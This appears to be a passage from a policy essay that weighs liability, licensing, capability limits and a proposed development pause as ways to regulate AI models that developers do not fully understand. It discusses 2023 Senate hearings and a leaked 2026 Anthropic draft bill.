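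Liability is attractive for cases like this because legislators don't have to decide in advance what counts as an adequate explanation. Blumenthal supported it in 2023, and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, also raised it, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023). But limited understanding makes negligence hard to prove. A victim usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and the company could reply that nobody could have predicted what its model did. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, removes this defence. It also gives developers a financial reason to find problems before release. However, the damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, so liability would deter it less than it should.

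Licensing applies earlier, and limited understanding makes the burden of proof especially important. Uncertainty about how a model works will tend to delay its release if the developer must show that it is safe, and to allow its release if the government must show that it is dangerous. This is partly why a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October 2026, became controversial. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but defended the company's overall record. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others.

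Licensing also needs a standard, and the explain-before-release example shows how much could depend on which one is chosen. For now, a regulator would probably have to set limits on dangerous capabilities and require strong safeguards for models that exceed them. Altman proposed something similar in 2023. This approach would not establish whether a model has hidden aims, but it would be easier to enforce than a requirement to explain the model.

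Others conclude that developers should stop building more powerful models until they understand them better. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development. Limited understanding alone does not justify a pause, because the same reasoning would have justified withdrawing GPT-2. Supporters also need to show that more powerful models could cause a catastrophe, that tests and safeguards would not prevent it, and that developers elsewhere would not continue. The pause would also need a condition for ending. If that condition were adequate understanding of the models, legislators would again have to choose a metric.

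A pause could give researchers time to study models that are not constantly being replaced, but they could use that time well only if they could tell real progress from better scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* names evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing open problems. This is a good argument for publicly funding work on these problems, whatever other rules a government adopts. Companies have commercial reasons to develop interpretability tools, but less reason to pay for tests that might show their tools do not work.
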